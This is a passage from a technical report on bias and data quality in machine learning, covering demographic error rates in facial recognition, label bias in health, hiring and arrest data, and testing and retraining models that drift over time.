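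Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has published more detailed figures, using 401 volunteers grouped by sex, age and ethnicity. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers a Cognitec algorithm that police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. Police ran about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). NPL searched a database of 180,000 photographs for people who were not in it and counted how often the algorithm still returned someone above a chosen similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. An audit by race alone would have missed this gap, and an audit by sex alone would have shown only 1.5% for men and 3.8% for women.

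Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false positives for everyone. But the algorithm then found the right photograph less often for Black people (87%) than for white people (91%) or Asian people (98%).

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. On the same volunteers, NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds within which the new algorithm made no errors for any group. At a threshold far above that range, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Most of the volunteers' photographs were good, but security camera pictures often aren't, so a perfect score in this test doesn't guarantee one in an investigation. In November 2026, police inspectors still reported that the algorithm they examined was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's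 *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article.

NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested live recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised volunteers on 89% of their passes, from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, but that spread was not statistically significant. The difference in false alerts was not significant either, but only three volunteers had any, even with a watchlist of 180,000, which is too few to reveal much. At a threshold of 50 there were more alerts, the differences between groups became significant, and NPL judged the system not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000.

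These tests measured the algorithms' output but did not examine the training photographs, so they cannot show that missing faces caused the gaps. Underrepresentation is a plausible cause of some of them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives differ when an algorithm's similarity scores are shifted for one group relative to another, and that a shortage of that group in the training images can produce the shift. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend more on the photographs. A camera may underexpose dark skin or be badly positioned for someone very tall. Better lighting might reduce such failures far more than adding training faces would.

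### Languages and countries

A language model has the same problem with text. It learns a language from whatever writing its developer could collect, and for many languages there isn't much. Some knowledge carries over between languages, so a model that learned chemistry from English text can answer some chemistry questions in Swahili.

Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on *MMLU-ProX*, which has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, so a difference in a model's scores reflects the language and not the difficulty of the subject. The models did well in languages with plenty of text and markedly worse in those with little, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Translation mistakes may account for part of this, and newer models may have smaller gaps.

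Testing a model with translated questions can show that its answers are worse in some languages, but not that they are irrelevant to the people asking. A model could score equally well in English and Swahili and still answer a Kenyan farmer's question about planting dates or land registration with advice suited to Iowa. To detect irrelevant answers, a developer needs questions written by local people about their own laws, schools and crops, and local graders to judge the answers. Counting documents by language also misses this problem, because English text is plentiful but much less of it is about Nigeria than about the United States.

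### Removing a group on purpose

The systems in the face and language tests differ in many ways, so those tests don't isolate the effect of a missing group. Ceccon and colleagues isolated it by deliberately damaging good data. They used seven datasets, one of them with two protected attributes, which gave eight settings. In each, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In separate runs they kept the group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative, so that a high-earning woman, for instance, was relabelled as a low earner. They left the test data intact, trained each model ten times and measured the equal opportunity gap.

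The table gives the average gap in percentage points for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, except in the two image datasets, where it gives the gap for a neural network. The last column shows how strong the proxy features are, measured by the AUC of a second model that predicts a person's group from the other features.

| Setting and disadvantaged group | Data intact | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
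|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, non-white | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
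| Skin conditions, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two settings. For chest X-rays, the gap rose from 1 point to 6, though part of that may be due to the smaller training set, since women had supplied nearly half the images. Income prediction for women is the clear exception to the general finding. The gap there rose from 8 points to 21, and from 10 to 30 with a random forest model, but keeping a fifth of the women in the data limited the increase to one or two points.

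The gap shrank when unmarried people were left out of the training data. The model found 37% of the unmarried high earners, up from 29% when they were included. Only 7% of unmarried people had high incomes, against 45% of married people, so a model trained only on married people probably predicted high incomes more readily.

The equal opportunity gap also does not capture all of the harm. In the skin images, it moved by only 2 points, which is within the noise. But balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right, changed significantly, from about a point higher for dark skin than for light skin to 3 points lower.

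Wrong labels did far more harm than removing women from the data. In chest X-rays, flipping all of the positive labels for women widened the gap from 1 point to 48. Flipping only a fifth of them widened it to 9, a larger gap than removing every woman had produced.

The size of the effect depended on proxy features. If the other features reveal who belongs to the group, the model can learn that positive cases are rare in that group and treat everyone else as before. If they don't, the error also affects predictions for people outside the group. With all the labels flipped in COMPAS, where proxies are weak, the gap barely changed, but the model found only 22% of the true positives among white defendants, down from 85%. The model had become much worse for both groups, so a stable gap doesn't show that the data are sound. Ceccon and colleagues confirmed the role of proxies by deleting the features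 most closely correlated with the group one at a time. As the proxies weakened, flipped labels widened the gap less.

They conclude from combining the two faults that if a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight settings, but in most of them the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The reduction was clear only in the setting with unmarried people, where leaving the group out also shrank the gap when no labels were flipped.

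These results seem to conflict with the learning curves, which showed a gap closing as the data grew. But Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole training set, while Ceccon and colleagues removed one group and kept everyone else. Both used the same census data on income, and their results are consistent if most of what predicts a high income for men also predicts it for women. The model would then need enough people overall, but the mix would matter little until one group was missing entirely.

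That condition is much less likely to hold for faces or speech. Education and hours worked are recorded in the same way for everyone, and a simple model can use them for a group missing from its training data. A face recognition model has to learn which details distinguish one person from another. If it was trained on few faces from a group, it may not have learned the details that vary within that group, and it will then give different people similar scores. A speech recogniser trained without examples of an accent has no information about how that accent's vowels sound. None of the eight settings involved recognising individuals or voices. The two image datasets were for detecting signs of disease, which may look much alike across groups, though this is less true of skin conditions.

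Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data about a group are scarce, they recommend using the data for testing first. A model can often learn about a small group from data about a large one, but an auditor needs data about the small group to measure the model's error rate on it.

### Three measures for a dataset

Most developers lack an intact test set, so Ceccon and colleagues also proposed a Data Bias Profile, which consists of three measures that a developer can compute from the suspect data alone.

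Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the cut-off example, with 950 people in one group and 50 in the other, it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Developers can interpret this figure only by comparing it with the difference in the population where the system will be used, which might be 0 or 0.8.

Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. The developer trains a model and checks how often it ranks a positive case above a negative one. Suppose it does so 85% of the time within group A and 75% within group B, a difference of 0.10. Suppose it also ranks A's positives above B's negatives 90% of the time, but B's positives above A's negatives only 70% of the time, a difference of 0.20. The separation difference is the average of these two differences, 0.15. Wrong labels in group B should raise it, because they give similar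 cases different labels.

The third measure is the proxy strength in the table. When the researchers injected one fault at a time, each measure responded to its own fault and stayed roughly level for the others, except on COMPAS, where separation difference hardly rose as they flipped more labels. The profile also gave some indication of which repair would help. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness towards unmarried people in the income data, where proxies were strong, but had almost no effect in the employment data, where they were weak.

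There are no thresholds yet for a bad score, so the measures are more useful for comparing datasets than for passing or failing one. Separation difference will rise even when the labels are right if the features predict the outcome less well for one group, as may be the case for female managers' pay. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the measures may not distinguish faulty data from accurate data about groups that really differ. A developer who finds a high value therefore has to look into how the labels were produced.

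## Checking what the labels measure

A developer who suspects label bias has to find out what people recorded when they made the labels. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) recommend starting from the decision that the system informs. The developer writes down what an ideal system would predict for that decision, and then what the model actually predicts, which can be hard to find out. In the playbook's example, a hospital team believes its software predicts "risk", and only the vendor's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's spending.

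The developer then asks who recorded that quantity, and whether they would have recorded it differently for two people in the same condition but from different groups. For medical data, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) suggests also asking whether a negative label could mean only that nobody tested the patient. The table adapts five of the playbook's examples.

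| Task | What the system should predict | What someone recorded instead | Why the record can differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Need for care | Cost of care, from insurance claims | Black patients with the same need receive less care |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating, based partly on the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
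| Clinic scheduling | A patient's choice not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with doctor, hospital and insurance |
| Grading knee arthritis | Severity of the disease | A radiologist's grade of an X-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

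The same label can suit one decision but not another. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They judged returning to be a poor measure of need because it depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek care as well as on illness. A hospital could use the same label without that problem if it only wanted to forecast how many beds it would fill.

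Finally, the developer compares the model's scores with a second measure of what they are meant to reflect, such as health. The developer divides people into bands by score and averages the second measure for each group within each band. When scores determine who gets help, a group that is sicker than another at the same score has to be sicker to get the same help.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

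Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, made this comparison for the algorithm mentioned earlier, which American health systems use to find patients with high medical needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration. The inputs did not include race.

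At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Because a count of conditions depends on diagnosis, the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated repeatedly swapping a healthier white patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

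The algorithm predicted its label, total medical spending in the following year, well. At any given score, Black and white patients cost roughly the same, and at the median score they averaged $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and doctors' own biases. Black patients also had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists.

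### Why accuracy checks could not reveal the fault

Suppose care costs 1,000 per unit of need in group A but 700 in group B, whose members receive less care for the same illness. A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least 10,000, and the model predicts every cost exactly. Members of A then qualify at 10,000/1,000 = 10 units of need, and members of B at 10,000/700, or about 14.3. A person with 12 units of need is admitted if they belong to group A, where their care costs 12,000, but not if they belong to group B, where it costs 8,400.

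When checked against cost, the model makes no errors in either group. It identifies everyone who will cost 10,000 or more, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. The result is different when the gap is measured against need. If need is spread evenly from 0 to 20 units in both groups, the programme admits everyone in A with more than 10 units of need, but only 57% of those in B, a gap of 43 points. More records or a fresh test set from the same insurer would not reveal this gap, because the labels would still be costs.

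Selection rates might not have raised suspicion either. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the hospital's records and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so a developer who looked only at shares might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. But they were sicker on average, and the simulation suggests that their share above the cut-off should have been much higher.

### Comparing candidate labels

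Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. One label, avoidable cost, is spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
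| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The new model also captured about a quarter less of the costs than the cost model had, which matters if the programme is partly meant to save money. The 26.7% share is still well below the simulated 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

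Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same fault. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Keeping the same inputs and training process but replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

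Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose AEquity, a method for comparing labels before training full models. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then reconstructs them. The developer trains it on samples of increasing size from each group and measures how quickly the reconstruction error falls. The method uses that curve to estimate how many examples each group needs, expressed as a power of two. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two estimates should be close.

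Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on the three labels from the care programme, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for the two groups differed by 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the data were compatible with no difference. Models trained on the three labels had similar predictive power, so comparing their accuracy would not have singled out the cost labels.

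This test used a case with a known answer, and the measure is indirect. Two groups can be equally easy to learn about even if one is much sicker, and a difference in ease can reflect a real difference in their illnesses. In national health survey data, the method ranked death within five years above death within one year as a label because the difference between Black and white people was smaller (0.60 against 1.00), but the five-year label doesn't help a doctor who needs to know which patients may die this year. AEquity can rank labels a developer already has, but it can't supply a better one or identify why a label is biased.

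### When more inputs make decisions worse

When a model's label is a proxy for the outcome that matters, an extra input may worsen predictions of that outcome, even though it generally improves predictions of the proxy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Their result shows a risk in the common practice of giving a model every available input on the assumption that useless ones do no harm.

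Their example is a model that predicts arrest as a stand-in for crime. Suppose that police make an arrest for half of all crimes in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and that where people live has no effect on how much crime they commit. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, have two past arrests each. The one from the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed about 4 crimes, and the other about 8. If both then move halfway towards an average of 6, they will commit 5 and 7 crimes in the next period, which will lead to 2.5 and 1.75 arrests. A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly give the first person the higher risk of arrest, although that person will commit fewer crimes. A model that uses only past arrests will give both people the same score, which is a smaller error.

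The general condition follows from a short calculation. Take a model trained on the proxy, and suppose that adding an input Z changes each prediction by c times the difference between a person's Z and the average Z of people with the same other inputs. The mean squared error on the true outcome then changes by

c² × V − 2c × C

where V is the average variance of Z among people with the same other inputs, and C is the average covariance of Z with the true outcome among them. The first term is always positive. The coefficient c has the same sign as Z's correlation with the proxy, so if Z is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, the second term adds to the error too. The input then makes predictions of the true outcome worse. It also does so if its correlation with the true outcome is zero.

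An input can do harm even when the signs match. Let b = C/V be the coefficient that would best predict the true outcome. The change then equals V × c × (c − 2b), so the input does harm when c is more than twice b. If the labels contain only random errors, c equals b and the input helps.

A developer can compute an input's correlation with the proxy from the data, but usually has to make assumptions about its correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 actual felony cases and rearrest records, but had to simulate the true offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions when they assumed that, at the same age and arrest record, people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less. Including it gave better predictions when they assumed that those people offend more, by a large enough margin. The results therefore don't show whether courts should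 use the neighbourhood.

Their health-care test had a measure of the true outcome. They trained two models to predict cost, using a version of the care programme's data that the original researchers had altered to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and more Black patients. The test removed 22 inputs together, so it can't show which of them made the larger model's selections worse.

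In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues advise developers to focus on the label rather than the inputs, because a model trained on a biased label will be biased whatever inputs it uses. This is sound advice for developers who can change the label. A developer who has only cost data can instead drop inputs that have no direct bearing on need.

### Past hiring decisions as labels

An employer that wants to predict who will do a job well may have records only of whom its recruiters chose. The usual example of how such records can skew a model's predictions is a recruiting tool at Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the tool based on accounts from five people familiar with the project.

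From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and places. The models learned from about 50,000 terms in résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

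Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Reuters did not report what label the models predicted, so biased hiring decisions are only one possible cause. Wang and colleagues list the case under unrepresentative data instead. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and recruiters hired a tenth of each group. Among applicants, the word "women's" would not help predict who was hired. But a model trained to distinguish hired people's résumés from those in a wider pool, half of them from women, would score résumés containing the word lower, because only 10 of the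 100 people hired were women.

A developer with the records could separate these explanations by comparing hiring rates for similarly qualified men and women, or by asking new assessors to rate a sample of the old résumés with names and other signs of gender removed. Later job performance would be another measure, but it exists only for the people the company hired, and supervisors' ratings may be biased too.

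### Arrests as labels

The labels behind risk scores such as COMPAS usually record whether police arrested a person again, not whether that person committed another crime. Many people assume this makes Black defendants look more dangerous than they are, and for some offences the evidence supports them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same, because officers were concentrated in certain areas.

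*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite difference for violent crime. It used police records from 16 American states, covering about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender each. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The difference was large for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for rape (27% and 25%).

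Location explained much of the racial gap in arrest rates. In Memphis, 89% of offenders in simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, 57% of offenders were Black, and police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but the records could not show which.

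These differences would distort a risk score. For simple assault, the arrest rates were 57% for white offenders and 43% for Black offenders. If a white person and a Black person each have a 50% chance of committing one such assault, the white person has a 28.5% chance of being arrested for it and the Black person 21.5%. A model that estimated these chances perfectly would therefore rate the Black person as safer. A developer who assumed that arrests overstate Black defendants' risk, and lowered their scores, would widen the error. A label that counts any arrest mixes drug offences with violent ones, and its overall bias could favour either group.

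The records omit crimes that nobody reported and include some wrongful arrests, and the 16 states do not represent the whole country.

### When every available label is biased

A critic may object that a second measure is no better than the first if every record comes from an unequal society. Obermeyer and colleagues concede in their playbook that their measures of health are biased too. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and hospitals have no blood pressure readings for people who stay away.

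An imperfect measure is still useful if the developer knows which way it errs. If Black patients see doctors less often, their records will omit more of their illnesses, and the true difference in health at a given score is probably larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. A result is also more credible when measures with different weaknesses support it. Diagnoses depend on a doctor's judgement much more than blood tests do, but both showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

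Labels from a different source can show what the original labels left out. Adebamowo and colleagues describe a study by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a model to predict patients' own reports of pain from knee X-rays. The model accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did. Although reports of pain are subjective, the model predicted them from the X-rays alone. Unless it relied on a spurious signal, the X-rays therefore contained signs of painful disease that the grades missed.

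For emergency triage, the playbook's researchers asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then translated those conditions into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes they could find in the records. By this measure, the existing triage rules caught critical conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

Developers can also collect better labels for a small number of people. One organisation in the playbook wanted to find patients with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had the blood test. Treating them as healthy would have taught a model to overlook people without access to a doctor. The organisation trained the model only on tested patients, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk. The results would also test the method's assumption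 that untested people resemble tested people with similar records. Kits sent only to high-risk people would not show how many cases the model had missed, so a developer should also send some to a random sample of the other untested people.

Where nobody can observe the true outcome, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for crime. If one version of the model does better under all of them, the developer can choose it without knowing which assumption is right. If the best version depends on the assumption, the developer needs evidence from outside the data about which assumption is right. For speeding, researchers got such evidence by using the movement of mobile phones to estimate how fast people drove. They found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding.

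## Testing whether a predictive model has gone out of date

Even labels that were right when recorded can become a poor guide, because medical care, the economy and people's circumstances change. A developer tests whether a model has gone out of date by comparing its predictions with recent outcomes. If the error has grown, the right repair depends on what changed.

### Two kinds of drift

Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and debts, and Y for the right answer, such as whether the applicant defaults. P(X) is how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y given X) is how likely each answer is for a given combination. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) calls a change in P(X) data drift and a change in the relation between X and Y concept drift.

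Suppose that 5% of a lender's low-debt applicants default and 20% of its high-debt applicants do. If 80% of applicants have low debts, 8% default overall. Now suppose that the share of high-debt applicants rises to half. The overall default rate rises to 12.5%, but only P(X) has changed. A model that learned the two rates is still right about each kind of applicant, and it correctly predicts the higher overall rate. If a recession instead raises the two rates to 10% and 30%, P(Y given X) has changed. The model still predicts 5% and 20%, which is now wrong even if the same kinds of people apply as before.

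A change in the mix of groups can still raise the error rate of a model that never learned the whole pattern. In the earlier example of an illness that begins at different marker values in two groups, a single cut-off misclassified nobody in group A and 10% of group B. If group B grows from 5% of patients to half, errors rise from 5 to 50 per thousand patients, even though neither the illness nor the model has changed.

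Real records often show both kinds of drift together. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Between 2013 and 2023, the share performed on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, which is a change in P(X). The share followed by an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. That fall could reflect healthier patients, which would be another change in P(X), or better aftercare that kept similar patients from returning, which would be a change in P(Y given X). Comparing patients with the same inputs in different years would help separate the two.

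A developer can detect a change in the inputs as soon as they arrive. To detect a change in P(Y given X), the developer has to wait for outcomes, which takes a month for patients' returns to hospital and may take years for loans. The labels may also have changed because different people are recording them or following new instructions. Côté and colleagues call this annotation drift, and a developer should rule it out before concluding that the world has changed.

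### Testing in time order

To imitate real use, a developer sorts the records by date, trains the model on the earlier ones and tests it on the later ones. Many developers instead split the records at random, which draws the training and test data from the same period. This makes the test too easy when neighbouring records resemble each other. If a machine takes a reading every second and a developer puts a random 80% of the readings in the training data, 96% of the test readings (1 − 0.2²) will have at least one immediate neighbour there.

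*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared random and time-ordered splits on second-by-second data from a Canadian coast guard ship. With random splits, all six models scored about as well on the test data as on the training data. When the last 20% of the records served as the test, models built from many decision trees did far worse than they had in training and fell behind the other family of models, which they had beaten under random splits. A developer who relied on the random split would therefore have chosen the wrong family. *TabReD* (2024) found a milder effect on several business datasets, where the lead of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, shrank in time-ordered tests.

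A random split overstates a model's performance by an amount that varies from day to day. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained models on five days of records to predict clicks on advertisements. For the simplest model, the AUC was 0.746 with a random split and 0.732 on the day after training. The calibration error, which measures how far predicted click rates are from actual ones, was 0.0051 with the random split and 0.0092 on the later day. When Liu moved the training period forward by one day, the difference in AUC disappeared, but the random split still understated the calibration error by about half. Part of the first difference in AUC may be due to the random split's larger training set. A developer therefore can't correct a random-split score by a fixed amount, and has to test on several later dates.

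In malware detection, the combined effect of unrealistic tests can be much larger. Malicious programs come in families of closely related programs, so having one member in the training data can make the others easy to recognise. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) note in *TESSERACT* that studies had reported F1 scores of 0.99 and higher. F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, they found that the performance of well-known detectors could fall by up to 50% under realistic conditions. Those conditions included the right proportion of malware as well as the right time order, so time accounts for only part of the drop.

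### Plotting error against age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) developed a test that other developers can copy to measure how fast a model ages, which a single later test does not show. They picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and measured the model's squared error at that date and again some days later. They then divided the second error by the first, so a ratio of 1 means no ageing and 2 means the squared error has doubled. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and delays, and plotted the ratio against the model's age.

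"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" reports tests of four types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, 91% showed ageing. That figure includes everything from slow decline to sudden failure, so it doesn't measure how serious the ageing was. The pairs are also not independent, since 15 of the datasets came from airports and 11 from individual shares.

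The shapes of the error curves are more useful to a developer than the overall figure. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model remained accurate throughout. Some models kept a low median error while their worst errors grew. In others, errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a test six months after training would have given a different result from a test after twelve months.

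Vela and colleagues argue that drift in the data cannot fully explain why models age, because they chose datasets without abrupt changes. But they checked for abrupt changes in the outcome, and the relation between inputs and outcome can change while the outcome itself looks steady. Their results better support the conclusion that a developer can't tell how much a model has aged from the data alone.

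Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024, *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*) measured how malware-detection models aged, using files that the antivirus company Avast received in the second half of 2019. They trained each model on four weeks of files and set it to raise a false alarm on about one harmless file in a thousand. In some weeks of October, models from July and early August found 60% to 75% of the malware, while models from September found over 95%. In late November, however, even old models found more than 80%. Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, so these models probably aged faster than most predictive models.

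### When to retrain, and on which data

Retraining on a fixed schedule is the simplest policy. The developer pays for computing and fresh labels each time, even when the model doesn't need them, and a model that fails suddenly stays in use until the next scheduled retraining. Retraining can also make a model worse, and Vela and colleagues report that this is one reason hospitals have avoided automating it.

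Frequent retraining can still remove most of the damage. Bošanský and colleagues compared regularly retrained models with an ideal model whose training data included some files from the test period, which wouldn't be available in practice. With weekly retraining on the Avast files, the ideal model was only slightly better. With monthly retraining on a public dataset, the ideal model found about 5 percentage points more malware at first and over 12 points more by October. The datasets differ in other ways, so the retraining schedule may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

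The second policy is to retrain when an alarm goes off. An alarm based on the inputs is easy to run but can go off needlessly, because some of Vela and colleagues' models stayed accurate while their inputs drifted. An alarm based on errors is more relevant, but it needs a steady supply of recent outcomes and goes off only after the model has made mistakes.

Davis and colleagues tested the second type of alarm on three models that predicted death, pneumonia and return to hospital after surgery. They trained the models on 2013 data and followed them until 2023. Without updates, all three became less accurate and less well calibrated. Over the ten years, the alarm led to two updates of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the hospital-return model. These updates recalibrated the models by adjusting their scores to match recent outcomes, without relearning the rule.

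Recalibration restored the accuracy of the hospital-return model, but not of the other two. However, the recalibrated model found a smaller share of the patients who returned to hospital than it had at the start, while the original model found a larger share over time. A likely reason is that recalibration lowered the scores as returns became rarer, so fewer patients scored above the cut-off. A hospital that wants to find as many of these patients as possible may need to choose a new cut-off after each update.

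The developer must also decide how much old data to keep. A common choice is a sliding window, which includes only the latest records. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2018), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management*, instead let an example's chance of being in the training sample fall gradually with its age, in proportion to

e^(−λ × age)

With λ = 0.058, an example that is 40 periods old is about a tenth as likely to be included as a new one. A simulation compared this gradual method with a sliding window, using data in which common and rare categories swapped places for ten periods and then swapped back. The first swap raised the error rate from about 18% to 50% under both methods, and both then recovered to about 16%. When the old pattern returned, the sliding window's error rate jumped to 40% because the window had dropped the old examples. The gradual method's error rate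 stayed near 15%. Its drawbacks are that it responds slightly more slowly to change and that developers must choose λ.

The most recent data can also be misleading. When Liu recalibrated the advertising models on the previous six hours of data, the calibration error got worse in 13 to 17 of 36 cases. On one day the simplest model's predictions were on average 0.3 percentage points too high, but in the six hours before that day they had been 0.7 points too low, so a correction based on those hours would have raised them further. Using twelve hours of data cut the number of harmful corrections to between 3 and 5, but using 24 hours raised it again. A sample of only 5% of the records, spread over the twelve hours, kept 88% of the benefit. The length of time covered therefore mattered more than the number of records, at least in this ten-day dataset.

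### Too little new data, and attempts to predict the change

Retraining can't help until there is enough new data. After COVID-19 arrived, two practitioners interviewed by Côté and colleagues found that their old data no longer fitted the problem and they had too little new data to replace it. One said, "We kind of just have to [wait] until enough time goes by". The pandemic also disrupted a model that warned hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Davis and colleagues report that its alerts rose by 43% and that it was temporarily switched off. Recalibration may be possible sooner than retraining because its simplest form estimates only one or two numbers, but it can't help if the inputs no longer predict the outcome.

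It would be better still to update a model before the change happens. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether past versions of a model can show what the next one should look like. One method assumes that the parameters will keep moving in the same direction:

predicted parameters = latest + α × (latest − previous)

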